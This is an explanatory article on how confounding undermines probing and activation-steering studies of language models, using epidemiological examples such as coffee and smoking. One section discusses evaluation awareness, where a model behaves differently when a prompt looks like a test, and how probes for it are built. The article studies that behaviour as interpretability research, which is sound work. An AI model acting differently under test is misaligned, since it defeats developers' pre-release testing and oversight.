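# Confounding and causal validity in probing and activation-steering studies of language models

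## What are probes, steering vectors and confounders?

Probing and activation steering are methods for studying the inside of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts whether a text has some property, such as positive sentiment, from the numbers the model computes while processing the text. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to the model's own numbers to change what it writes. Researchers make both from two sets of examples, one with the property and one without. Because they seldom assign the property at random and instead collect texts that already have it, the two sets tend to differ in topic, length, layout or wording as well. Epidemiologists call this problem confounding, and they face it when they compare people who drink coffee with people who do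 not.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *PatchLens*, which presents a browser tool for non-experts, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) report that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier token positions, and a multilayer perceptron then transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. A final step converts the last layer's activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the model chooses the next token using those probabilities.

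A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not replace it. Leaving aside some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the update in a form that amounts to

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ),

where h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) and m(ℓ) are the outputs of that layer's attention and perceptron. The running total is the residual stream. Whatever one layer writes into it remains there for later layers unless one of them cancels it. For the same reason, a vector that a researcher adds at one layer carries on into all the following ones.

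Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, and each layer produces an activation of 4,096 numbers for every token, so a 100-token prompt produces about 13 million numbers. Any one of these numbers may not have a meaning that a person can interpret.

### Training a probe

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, followed a typical recipe. For a probe that detects ambition they generated 11,854 short texts, half of which express ambition. They ran each text through the model and saved one activation per layer, either the one at the last token or the average over all tokens. They trained the probe on 70% of the texts, used 10% for validation and kept the last 20% for the test. A linear probe computes a score

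s = w · h + b.

Here w holds one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers in h, and b is a constant. The dot product w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. Another function squeezes s into the range from 0 to 1, and an output above 0.5 counts as "present". Training adjusts w and b in small steps to make the outputs fit the labels as closely as possible. The weights w define a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and s measures how far along that direction an activation lies.

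Accuracy is the share of held-out texts that the probe labels correctly. It depends on the threshold and on the mix of texts. If 95 messages in 100 are harmless, a probe that labels everything harmless is 95% accurate. Many studies therefore report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Suppose two texts with the concept score 2.1 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.9 and −1.3. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random guessing gives about 0.5. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) used random directions as a baseline and got an AUROC of 0.517.

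Researchers call a property decodable when a probe for it succeeds on held-out examples by either measure. But the held-out texts usually come from the same collection as the training texts, so any quirk that separates the two classes in the training texts also separates them in the held-out texts. A probe that relies on the quirk therefore passes this test easily.

### From a difference of means to a steering vector

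There is a simpler way to get a direction, with no training loop at all. Average the activations of the examples with the concept, average those of the examples without it, and subtract:

v = mean(h, with concept) − mean(h, without concept).

This difference of means can serve as a probe, with v · h as the score, and Nguyen and colleagues built theirs in this way. It can also serve as a steering vector. The researcher replaces the activation h with

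h + αv

during the model's run, where α sets the strength of the push and a negative α reverses it. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, the researchers split 100 items into halves for training and testing. They took the mean difference between two kinds of response at layer 40, scaled it to length 1, and added αv at every token position while the model wrote. The model always produced its most probable next token, so chance played no part in the wording, and a run with α = 0 showed how much the answers drifted for reasons unrelated to steering.

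Subtraction leaves every average difference between the two sets of examples, wanted or not. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, warn that the two sets of prompts often differ in length, syntax, answer format and task framing, so the vector may encode these artifacts instead of the concept. Trained probes may have the same problem. Barez and colleagues give the example of a part-of-speech probe that responds to how common a word is. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post on research from 2019, describes a "probe confounder problem", in which a probe combines signals unrelated to the property, such as the identity of each word, and memorizes the right answers from them.

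### Confounding, and how a trial removes it

*Coffee Consumption and Lung Cancer Risk*, a Japanese study with an average follow-up of 17 years, found that 43.4% of the men who drank no coffee were smokers, compared with 76.9% of the men who drank five or more cups a day. If coffee had no effect on lung cancer, and 5% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers developed the disease (these rates are invented), then 2.7% of the non-drinkers and 4.1% of the heavy drinkers would develop it. The heavy drinkers' rate would be about one and a half times as high because more of them smoke.

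Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, explain that confounding can arise when an exposure and an outcome share a common cause that the study has not controlled. Here, smoking, or the way of life that goes with it, increases coffee drinking (the exposure), and smoking increases the risk of cancer (the outcome). A confounder can also hide an association. In the Japanese study, there were 403 cancers among 13,191 non-drinkers (3.1%) and 49 among 1,434 heavy drinkers (3.4%), a much narrower gap than in the invented case. Age may be part of the reason, since the heavy drinkers were on average almost five years younger.

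P(cancer | coffee) is the cancer rate among people who happen to drink coffee, while P(cancer | do(coffee)) is the rate that would result if someone intervened and made everybody drink it, regardless of their other habits. In the invented example, the rate among heavy coffee drinkers is 4.1%. If half the population smokes, the rate is 3% under both do(coffee) and do(no coffee). A study's estimand is the exact quantity the study is meant to estimate. For someone deciding whether to give up coffee, the estimand is the difference between the two do() rates, which is zero. The observed gap of 1.3 percentage points is correct, but it measures a different quantity.

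A randomized trial estimates the do() difference directly. The researcher tosses a coin for each participant to decide who drinks coffee. Because the coin toss is unrelated to smoking, both groups have the same share of smokers on average. The same is true of any other trait, including those nobody measured. A small trial can still be unbalanced by chance. If twenty people, ten of them smokers, are split at random into two groups of ten, there is an 18% chance that one group gets seven or more of the smokers. With several thousand participants, imbalances of that proportion almost never occur.

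### Doing without the coin

Few people would let a researcher dictate their coffee drinking for 17 years, so most evidence on such questions comes from observation, followed by adjustment. To adjust for smoking, one compares drinkers with non-drinkers among smokers only, makes the same comparison among non-smokers, and averages the results according to how common smoking is in the population. With A for the exposure, Y for the outcome and C for the confounder,

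P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σ P(Y | A = a, C = c) × P(C = c),

where the sum runs over the possible values c. In the invented example the comparison is 5% against 5% among smokers and 1% against 1% among non-smokers, and the effect of coffee correctly comes out at zero. Igelström and colleagues list other routes to the same end, among them restricting the study to one group, matching exposed people with similar unexposed ones, regression, and weighting.

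If a confounder is missing from C or poorly measured, the formula leaves some bias, called residual confounding. *Coffee consumption and overall and cause-specific mortality*, a study of Norwegian women, found higher mortality above six cups a day in the full cohort but not among non-smokers, and attributes the excess to residual confounding by smoking. A larger sample reduces chance error but not this bias. NEJM's *Coffee — Lots of It — Associated with Reduced Mortality* (2012) summarizes a study of more than 400,000 people in which, after adjustment, men who drank six or more cups a day had a 10% lower mortality rate than men who drank none, and women a 15% lower one. Even so, the researchers cautioned that the association might not be causal.

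Adjustment also requires positivity, the condition that both values of the exposure can occur within each group compared. If every heavy coffee drinker smoked, there would be no heavy coffee drinkers among the non-smokers, and no calculation could recover the missing rate from the data. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* distinguishes combinations that cannot exist, such as a hysterectomy in a person born without a uterus, from combinations that are possible but absent from the sample. The effect is undefined for a group in which the combination is impossible, but if the combination is only absent from the sample, collecting more data may be enough. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance* notes that researchers can check positivity directly against the data, but not the absence of unmeasured confounders.

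### A probe for test prompts

Developers test a language model before releasing it, but the tests are much less useful if the model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. Researchers have therefore asked whether a model's activations distinguish test prompts from real use, a capacity they call evaluation awareness. The obvious way to find out is to train a probe on examples of each.

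*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examines the usual choice of examples. The test prompts come from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard collections of exam-style questions on general knowledge, school science and arithmetic. The prompts for real use are opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with a chatbot. The target is whether the prompt is meant to test the model or to get its help. But the exam questions also have a rigid layout, often with lettered answer options, while the chat messages are free-form. Format is a nuisance that varies with the label in every example, because the choice of source fixed both.

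Length was also a confounder, since the exam questions had a median of 248 characters and the chat messages 113. Devbunova controlled for it by matching, a method used in epidemiology. She sorted the exam questions into 30 bins by length and drew the same number of chat messages from each bin, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. This was possible because both sources contain longer and shorter texts. Matching on format is not possible with these sources because they contain no free-form exam questions and no chat messages with lettered options, which violates the positivity assumption.

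However, it fails in the milder way, because a chat message can have the layout of an exam question. A researcher can rewrite a message to have that layout, whereas an epidemiologist can't change a patient's past. Devbunova filled one of the two empty combinations with rewritten chat messages and the other with conversational test items.

Researchers can also build matched examples from the start. Abdelwahab and colleagues generated each pair of texts from a common template so that, as far as possible, the texts differed only in the concept. The probe in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style and length, one framed as a test and the other as a request for help. This removes the layout problem, but the probe may respond either to the prompt's purpose or to particular words that announce a test, and 16 pairs is a small sample for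 telling which.

### What one might want to know about the probe

Suppose the probe trained on exam questions and chat messages sorts held-out prompts almost without error. To find out which features of the text change its score s, we can intervene on the text by rewriting a free-form prompt in exam layout while keeping its purpose, or by changing its purpose while keeping the layout. The estimand for each intervention is the average change in s. Measuring these effects would not explain the model's behaviour, because the probe only reads activations and its score has no effect on what the model writes.

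An activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, as Barez and colleagues note. Testing whether the model uses the direction therefore requires a different intervention, in which a researcher changes the activation and observes the output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this change as do(h := h̃), where h̃ is the value that replaces the activation h. In their example, the estimand compares the rate of refusal under do(h := h̃) with the ordinary rate. The fact that an activation predicts refusal is not enough to determine this estimand, because another concept in an earlier layer could influence both. Steering is an intervention of this type that replaces h with h + αv.

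Either finding may also fail to hold on other data. Joshi and colleagues describe this as a recurring problem in the field, with edits that suppress a behaviour on the test set but prove brittle when the prompts change. The test-prompt probe could fail in this way if it had tracked the format of prompts rather than their purpose. Students paste exam questions into chatbots for help with homework, and developers write tests that imitate casual conversation. The probe would misclassify such prompts, even though nothing in the model had changed.

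## How far do probing and steering studies resemble observational studies?

After training a probe to recognize test prompts, a researcher still has to find out which features of a text change the probe's score, whether the model uses the probe's direction, and whether the answers hold on other data. The methods of epidemiology help with these questions only to the extent that probing and steering studies have the same parts as observational studies and share their weaknesses. The parts are easy to match, but the weaknesses differ a good deal from one question to the next.

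### Matching the parts

| Part | Coffee study | Probe: text and activation | Activation and answer, as they occur | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | a person | a text | one run on a prompt | one run on a prompt |
| Exposure | drinking coffee | the target, such as being a test prompt | how far the activation lies along the probe's direction | the strength α of the added vector |
| Outcome | lung cancer | the activation, or the score s | the model's answer | the model's answer |
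| What assigns the exposure | the person's habits | the dataset builder, usually by choosing a source | the prompt, by way of the earlier layers | the researcher |
| What may go unmeasured | way of life | topic, layout, wording | features of the prompt that nobody has named | nothing that differs between two runs on one prompt |

The researcher sets the exposure directly only in the last column. A dataset builder could assign the target at random but seldom does, and in the fourth column the model computes the exposure from the prompt.

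A probe is also trained to infer a cause from its effect. The text produces the activation, and the probe infers the text's label from that activation, much as a doctor infers a disease from a symptom. The inference can be wrong when the effect has more than one possible cause, as when an activation responds to a text's layout as well as its purpose.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026), which applies these ideas to comparisons between training runs, lists three conditions under which an association equals a causal effect: positivity, exchangeability and the stable unit treatment value assumption. Exchangeability means that the groups would have had the same average outcomes if they had received the same exposure. The stable unit treatment value assumption requires, among other things, that one unit's exposure not affect other units' outcomes. Vaccination violates this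 requirement, because vaccinating one person also protects their neighbours. Separate prompts satisfy it almost automatically, because a model with fixed weights carries nothing over from one prompt to the next. Positivity and exchangeability are harder to satisfy.

### From text to activation: gender in Spanish nouns

In *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) examined the case in the text-and-activation column for older language models such as BERT and GPT-2. Their exposure is the grammatical gender of a Spanish noun, and their outcome is the noun's activation. The writer's intended meaning is a common cause of the noun's gender and the words around it, so sentences with feminine nouns differ from sentences with masculine ones in more than gender.

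They compared two estimates of the effect of gender:

ψ(naive) = mean(h, masculine sentences) − mean(h, feminine sentences)

ψ(paired) = mean over all sentences of [h(masculine version) − h(feminine version)].

The naive estimate is the difference of means that researchers use to build probes and steering vectors. Its two averages are taken over different contexts. For the paired estimate, a program rewrote every sentence with the opposite gender, changing articles and adjectives to agree, so that both averages cover the same contexts. A sentence about a woman who gave birth to six babies became one about a man who did so. That sentence is odd, but rewriting every sentence this way breaks the link between gender and subject matter.

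Probes that predicted gender from sentence-level activations scored above 90% on the original sentences but around 60%, close to chance, on data that included the rewritten ones. Some of the drop may come from bad rewriting, since a Spanish speaker who checked a sample accepted only 76% of the gender changes. But if half the sentences were rewritten and the probes misclassified every faulty one, their accuracy would still be near 80%. Most of the original score therefore seems to have depended on context.

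The method cannot compare genders for a noun that has only one. *Puente* (bridge), for example, is always masculine, so it has no feminine version to compare it with, and changing the gender would mean changing the noun. Amini and colleagues identify this as a violation of positivity and restrict the gender study to nouns for people and animals.

### From activation to answer: the prompt as a common cause

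A prompt that asks for help with a bomb may push the activation at some layer far along a certain direction and lead to a refusal, even if no later layer uses that direction. The prompt is then a common cause of the exposure (the activation) and the outcome (the refusal), as smoking was for coffee and cancer.

A probe reads only one direction in a layer's activations. The later layers compute the next token from that layer's activations at all token positions, so the prompt can affect the answer only through those activations. A probe on Llama-3-8B reduces the 4,096 numbers at one position to a single score. The prompt can therefore influence the answer in many ways through the other directions and positions, without going through what the probe measures.

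*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a readable pattern that a model hardly relies on for the task in which it appears. Aswal and colleagues studied small models that reason in vectors fed back into the network instead of in written steps. One of them, Coconut, answers questions by following links through a graph. After each vector, its word probabilities spread over the nodes it could have reached by then and shift towards the right ones. Earlier researchers had interpreted this pattern as a search in progress. Deleting the vectors reduced accuracy on the graph questions only from 98.0% to 97.8%, but it cut accuracy on arithmetic problems from 35.7% to 7.7%.

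A model might use its vectors when it has them and another method when it does not. To test this, the researchers also ran the model on a different question and copied the original vectors into that run. On the graph task, this restored none of the original behaviour. Reading the pattern could not have shown them which of the two tasks depended on the vectors.

### The case against the comparison

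Researchers can delete and transplant vectors in a language model, but epidemiologists cannot intervene in this way. This difference is the basis of a serious objection to comparing probing and steering studies with observational studies. The problems of observational studies come from ignorance of the system and lack of control over it, whereas a language model is a program. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that in one sense we already know all the model's low-level causal facts, because every activation follows from the input and the weights by known arithmetic. It adds that, unlike weather, brains or economies, such a model allows us to measure and manipulate its smallest variables "with perfect precision and accuracy".

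Researchers can describe a network as a deterministic causal model, which is a set of variables with a function for each that computes its value from the others. An intervention replaces one of these functions with a constant, which can affect only the variables downstream. Such an intervention is an idealization in medicine, but researchers can carry it out in a network with a few lines of code.

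The practical gain is large. A patient either takes a drug or does not, and nobody ever sees the other outcome. With a network, write y(x, h̃) for the answer to prompt x when the activation has been set to h̃, and h(x) for the activation that the prompt produces by itself. The effect on this one prompt is

y(x, h̃) − y(x, h(x)),

where y is a number, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. Two runs are enough to compute both terms. If the model always picks its most probable token, or draws its random numbers from the same seed, nothing else differs between the runs. Each prompt serves as its own control. Clinical researchers approach this with crossover trials, in which each patient takes the drug and the placebo in turn, but they have to hope that the first treatment has worn off. A network starts every run from exactly the same state.

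Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 prompts without steering and 80 with it. The added vector caused the increase of 50 percentage points on these prompts, and no confounder can explain it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is critical of the field's statistics, but it lists full access to models and the ability to intervene on them arbitrarily among the field's advantages over other sciences.

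This is a strong argument about what researchers can do, but it describes probing studies less well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats a network together with its distribution of inputs as a causal model, and in that model a probe's accuracy is still an observational quantity. It remains a correlation even when researchers could have intervened.

### Why a complete record does not permit adjustment

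A weaker form of the objection is that researchers could adjust for the prompt instead of intervening. Epidemiologists worry about confounders they failed to measure, but here the prompt is recorded, and any common cause of the activation and the answer is either in the prompt or computed from it.

Let A be the position of the activation along the direction, which for simplicity is either high or low, and let X be the complete prompt. The adjustment formula becomes

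P(Y | do(A = a)) = Σ P(Y | A = a, X = x) × P(X = x).

Each term in the formula needs the refusal rate among runs on prompt x in which A took the value a. Suppose there are four prompts, of which the first two produce a high value of A and a refusal, and the other two produce a low value and an answer. The formula needs a refusal rate for each prompt at each value of A, eight in all, but the data provide only four. More runs would not provide the rest, because the network computes the same activation every time it runs a given prompt. P(A = high | X = x) is 1 for two of the prompts and 0 for the other two, while positivity requires it to be strictly between 0 and 1.

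*Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024) calls a variable "functional" if its direct causes fully determine its value. Such a variable can still take all its values across the data, high on some prompts and low on others, but it takes only one value on any given prompt. While the model runs normally, the missing combinations of prompt and value are impossible, so collecting more data would not supply them.

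Setting the activation by hand makes them possible. A researcher forces a low value on the first prompt, and the model's answer fills the empty cell. The model's determinism therefore prevents adjustment but also lets each prompt serve as its own control when a researcher intervenes.

The other solution is to describe the prompt less fully, as researchers who study the effects of text on people have had to do for years. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, ask whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. Topic and writing level may influence both tone and reply time, so the analysis should adjust for them. But it can't adjust for the entire email, because the text determines the tone and no email is both polite and rude.

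Their solution is to train a model that predicts the reply time of each email x twice, once as if it were polite and once as if it were rude. This gives two numbers, Q(1, x) and Q(0, x), and they keep only this pair as the description of the email. Polite and rude emails can share the same pair, so they can be compared again. The procedure assumes that the text contains every common cause of tone and reply time, that readers perceive the tone the writer intended, and that both tones remain possible once the other details are removed.

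Adjusting for too much detail does harm even when the true confounder is simple. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) describes a simulation with a single hidden confounder, in which both exposures could occur at every level of the confounder. The analyst sees only many sparse stand-ins for it, as happens with words. Adjusting for all of them made the estimated probability of exposure drift towards 0 or 1. Many methods weight each unit by the inverse of that probability, so a unit with a probability of 0.01 counts a hundred times and the estimate becomes unstable. The review *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) lists the consequences of high-dimensional text data as an open problem.

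For activations, a coarser description of the prompt might record only topic and layout. A researcher could then compare refusal rates between chemistry questions with lettered options that produce a high value of A and those that produce a low one. But these prompts can differ in A only because their text differs in some further way, and that difference may affect refusal by another route. A person may drink more coffee because a café opened next to their office, which has nothing to do with their health, whereas activations in an undisturbed network vary only with the input. With observational data on activations, the researcher must therefore either adjust for the full prompt, which violates positivity, or adjust for a coarser description, which may leave residual confounding. One can still look for wording that affects the answer only through A.

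### Three kinds of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself answer a question on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the rungs with the example of refusal by language models.

On the rung of association, the researcher asks whether an activation h predicts refusal y, meaning that P(y | h) differs from P(y). A successful probe shows that it does, which supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal.

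Comparing P(y | do(h := h̃)) with P(y) belongs to the intervention rung of Pearl's causal ladder. A difference shows that replacing the activation changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not establish whether the model has other means of refusing, or whether the intervention would work against new jailbreaks.

A counterfactual question concerns one particular run. For example, if a user tricked the model into answering a harmful prompt, what activation value would have made it refuse that prompt in that run? Pearl's method for answering such questions has three steps: infer the background conditions of the run, change the variable, and compute the result under the same conditions. Joshi and colleagues argue that the usual way of replacing activations carries out only the second step, so counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without further supervision.

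That seems too pessimistic about activations. In a run without random sampling, the prompt and the weights are the only background conditions, and both are known, so rerunning x₀ with a different activation gives exactly what the model would have written. The difficulty is real for concepts. To answer "Would the model have refused if it had recognized the request as harmful?", one must know which change to h amounts to recognizing harm. Joshi and colleagues themselves list the question of when replacing activations coincides with a counterfactual as an open problem.

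### How often claims go beyond the evidence

The same researchers ran a pilot audit of how papers on the inner workings of models word their conclusions. They took 186 claims from 50 papers published from 2021 to 2026, without a formal sampling scheme. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, read each paper under human oversight and rated both the rung each claim's method can reach and the rung its wording implies. Probing was rated as reaching the first rung, association, and steering the second, intervention. For wording, "predicts" counted as the first rung, "mediates" as the second, and "encodes", "represents" or "the circuit" as the third.

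One claim had no method to rate. Of the other 185, 99 (53.5%, 95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%) were worded at a higher rung than their method supports. The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two rungs for 23. A typical two-rung case is a probe result reported as "the model encodes X". The rate was about the same in abstracts (53.3%) as in the rest of the papers (52.9%).

To test this figure, seven language models, including Opus 4.5, rated the same claims again from fixed instructions. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was 0.66 for the method's rung and 0.56 for the rung of the claim's wording. The researchers had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance, so the ratings of wording fell short. All seven models agreed on the wording of only 34.4% of the claims. The share of claims with a gap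 ranged from 34.4% to 65.6% depending on the model, and Opus 4.5 gave 41.9% from the fixed instructions alone. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction, but language models that learned from similar text may share mistakes.

The result depends heavily on how one reads a few terms. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many authors write "encodes" when they mean "is decodable from", and that "the circuit" may just mean the circuit they found. Reclassifying the 12 claims whose gap rested only on such conventions lowers the share to 47.0%. The paper also treats "encodes" inconsistently. Its audit places the word on the third rung, but its checklist for authors places "X encodes Y" under association, so a probing study that followed the checklist could still receive a two-rung gap in the audit.

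They warn against citing the figure as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy, and the audit can't justify that use, since it measured wording and not whether the findings were correct. It does support the more modest conclusion that in about half of these claims, a reader who takes the verbs at face value will infer more causation than the method can show.

### Probing as a causal model of its own

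A probe is trained on the correct labels, so some of its success may come from learning to work out the label from raw traces of the text, even if the language model never did. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) addresses this with a causal model of the entire procedure, from the creation of the language model's training text to the testing of the probe.

They start from the rules M that generate the text. M affects the probe's measured accuracy along three paths: through the text on which the language model trains, through the labels on which the probe trains, and through the labels used to test it. Only the first path concerns what the language model has learned. To isolate it, one would change the rules for the language model alone. Let acc(M₀, M₁) be the accuracy when the language model learns from text produced by M₀ and the probe trains and is tested on labels produced by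 M₁. With M′ as an alternative set of rules, the desired effect is

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M).

The second term requires training another language model, which is very expensive. Jin and Rinard instead measure acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′), which requires only another probe. If acc(M, M′) is at least as large as acc(M′, M), the measured difference cannot exceed the desired one, so a positive measurement implies a positive effect. If acc(M′, M′) is at least as large as acc(M, M), the same holds when M and M′ exchange roles.

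The experiment used a model with 350 million parameters, trained on programs that move a robot around an 8 × 8 grid. The model's input contained the program and the robot's first and last states, and the probe had to recover the states in between. Under the alternative rules, the instructions to turn left, turn right and move forward exchanged meanings. The two sets of rules are equally hard, so both conditions hold.

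The subtraction reversed the ranking of the results. Programs in the training text ended after 6 to 10 steps, so the model had seen final states only for those steps. A probe with one hidden layer reached about 48% accuracy on states at those steps and about 52% on earlier and later ones. After subtraction, about 12 percentage points remained for steps 6 to 10 and about 4 for the others, so the language model contributed less to the task with the higher raw accuracy.

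All the differences in the main experiment were positive, which is good evidence that this model had learned something about the intermediate states, but does not show that the model uses them when it writes. The difference also depends on the choice of alternative. When only left and right changed places, the robot's path was usually a mirror image, the labels hardly changed, and the difference fell to around zero.

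The method is hard to apply to ordinary language because it requires specifying what the text would have looked like under other rules. Jin and Rinard, for example, ask what the data would be in a world where "dog" is an adverb. When a label has only one right answer, there is no alternative to subtract. Sentiment and evaluation awareness pose a related problem because nobody can write down the rules that produced the training text.

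### Verdicts on the three questions

Studies of the features that change a probe's score closely resemble observational studies, because texts collected from different sources have confounders in the ordinary sense. Researchers can often turn such a study into an experiment by rewriting the texts or assigning their attributes at random. They can't do this when an attribute is inseparable from its word, as grammatical gender is for the Spanish word *puente*.

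A probe alone provides only weak observational evidence about whether the model uses a direction, because its main confounder is the whole prompt, which can't be fully adjusted for. Steering is a true experiment, with tighter control than a clinical trial can achieve. But it still has an observational part, the vector, which may combine the target with whatever else differed between the two sets of examples used to compute it.

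Transfer to other data is as uncertain for steering as it is for probes, since an average effect depends on the prompts used to compute it. Amini and colleagues' Spanish experiment gives some idea of what an intervention adds. The paired estimates from two collections of natural text pointed in nearly the same direction, while the naive estimates varied more with the choice of collection. However, a paired estimate from 2,740 pairs of template sentences bore little resemblance to those from natural text.

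## How does a confounder in the dataset get into a probe?

When a nuisance attribute varies with the target in the training texts, a probe trained on them picks up some of it. A simple model of activations shows how much, and how the probe can score almost perfectly on held-out texts while responding strongly to the wrong attribute.

### The arithmetic for a difference of means

Suppose every activation is a sum of three parts:

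h = Tu + Nv + ε.

T is 1 if the text has the target property and 0 if it does not, and N is defined the same way for the nuisance property. The vectors u and v are what the target and the nuisance add to the activation, and ε is noise that averages zero and is unrelated to both properties. For the test-prompt probe, T would stand for "this prompt is a test" and N for "this prompt has an exam layout". Half the texts have the target property, and T and N agree with probability ρ in both classes, so that P(N = 1 | T = 1) = P(N = 0 | T = 0) = ρ. At ρ = 0.5 the two properties are unrelated. At ρ = 1 they always occur together, so the dataset provides no way to tell them apart, as with the exam questions and chat messages.

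The two class averages and their difference are

mean(h | T = 1) = u + ρv

mean(h | T = 0) = (1 − ρ)v

difference of means = u + (2ρ − 1)v.

The factor 2ρ − 1 is how much more common the nuisance is in one set of texts than in the other. The same rule applies to the coffee example, where smoking added 4 percentage points to the risk of cancer and the share of smokers was 33.5 points higher among heavy coffee drinkers than among non-drinkers. Coffee itself contributed nothing, so the product, 0.335 × 4, accounts for the whole observed gap of 1.3 points.

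Now take 1,000 texts with ρ = 0.9, and let u and v have length 1 and stand at right angles. The difference of means is u + 0.8v, and its dot product with an activation gives these average scores:

| Text has | Number of texts | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| target and nuisance | 450 | 1.8 |
| target only | 50 | 1.0 |
| nuisance only | 50 | 0.8 |
| neither | 450 | 0 |

Adding the target to a text raises the probe's score by 1, and adding the nuisance raises it by 0.8, regardless of whether the other is present. So an edit that flips only the nuisance moves the score 80% as far as an edit that flips only the target.

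That gap has to be measured on texts in which the target and the nuisance are unrelated. In the 1,000 texts above, the class averages are 1.72 and 0.08, and dividing by their inflated gap of 1.64 would understate the sensitivity as 0.49.

The sensitivity also depends on the lengths of the vectors. If v is twice as long as u, the sensitivity becomes 4 × (2ρ − 1), which is already 0.8 at ρ = 0.6. A conspicuous attribute such as layout could plausibly have a longer vector than a subtle one such as the purpose of a prompt, in which case even a mild imbalance would distort the probe considerably.

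### What training changes

A difference of means takes no account of how activations vary within a class. A trained probe can do better, because it can learn from the 100 texts in which target and nuisance disagree. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give the formula for the Fisher discriminant, the direction that best separates two classes relative to the spread inside them:

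w ∝ Σ⁻¹ × (difference of means).

Here ∝ means "proportional to", and Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which measures how widely activations within a class spread in each direction. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks the components along directions with a wide spread. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, gives the same direction if both classes have bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance.

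In the simple model, each class spreads along v because some of its texts have the nuisance and some do not. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, and u and v are again at right angles with length 1, the formula gives

w ∝ u + (2ρ − 1) × σ² / (σ² + ρ(1 − ρ)) × v.

With ρ = 0.9, the weight on v falls from 0.8 to 0.59 when σ = 0.5, and to 0.08 when σ = 0.1. A trained probe therefore drops most of the nuisance when the target is easy to read, but keeps much of it when the target is hard to read, because the nuisance then adds evidence about the label.

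This calculation assumes unlimited data, but a probe often has more weights than training examples. A linear probe can then usually fit its training set without error. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found such a perfect fit for all 148 visual concepts they tested in an image-recognition network, with 100 training images per concept. Many directions fit such data perfectly, and logistic regression with little or no penalty on its weights tends towards the one with the maximum margin, which is the greatest distance between the boundary and the nearest examples.

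Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a maximum-margin probe can use a nuisance feature even when the target feature alone separates the classes. Their condition is that the nuisance feature also separates the classes among the examples nearest the boundary. Suppose each example is described by two numbers, a target feature and a nuisance feature. The hard examples are (1, 1) in the first class and (−1, −1) in the second, and the easy ones are (3, −1) in the first and (−3, 1) in the second. A probe that reads only the target feature classifies everything correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both features equally does so with a margin of 1.41, so maximum-margin training selects it. The outcome is the same if hard and easy examples are equally numerous, in which case the nuisance feature is unrelated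 to the label over the whole dataset.

### When the two directions overlap

There is a second way in for the nuisance, and balanced data does not close it. Let u and v still have length 1 but point partly the same way, with u · v = c. Flipping the nuisance now moves the difference-of-means score by

(2ρ − 1 + c) / (1 + (2ρ − 1)c)

of the target gap. At ρ = 0.5 this is simply c. With an overlap of 0.4 and perfectly balanced texts, the nuisance still moves the score by 0.4 of the gap.

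On balanced data, the difference of means is unbiased and equals u, the vector that the target adds to an activation. Using u to infer the target from an activation is still a problem, because part of what the nuisance adds also lies along u.

A model may represent two features with overlapping directions because they tend to occur together in its training data. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied small networks that compress a list of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage into a much shorter vector and then reconstruct the list. When the vector was very short, or when training penalized large weights, words that tend to occur together received similar directions, so "December" contributes to the reconstruction of "Christmas". If large language models do something similar, an association between two attributes in the model's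 training text would remain in its geometry, and balancing the probe's dataset wouldn't remove it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that, in theory, two features can have almost the same direction and still be readable separately.

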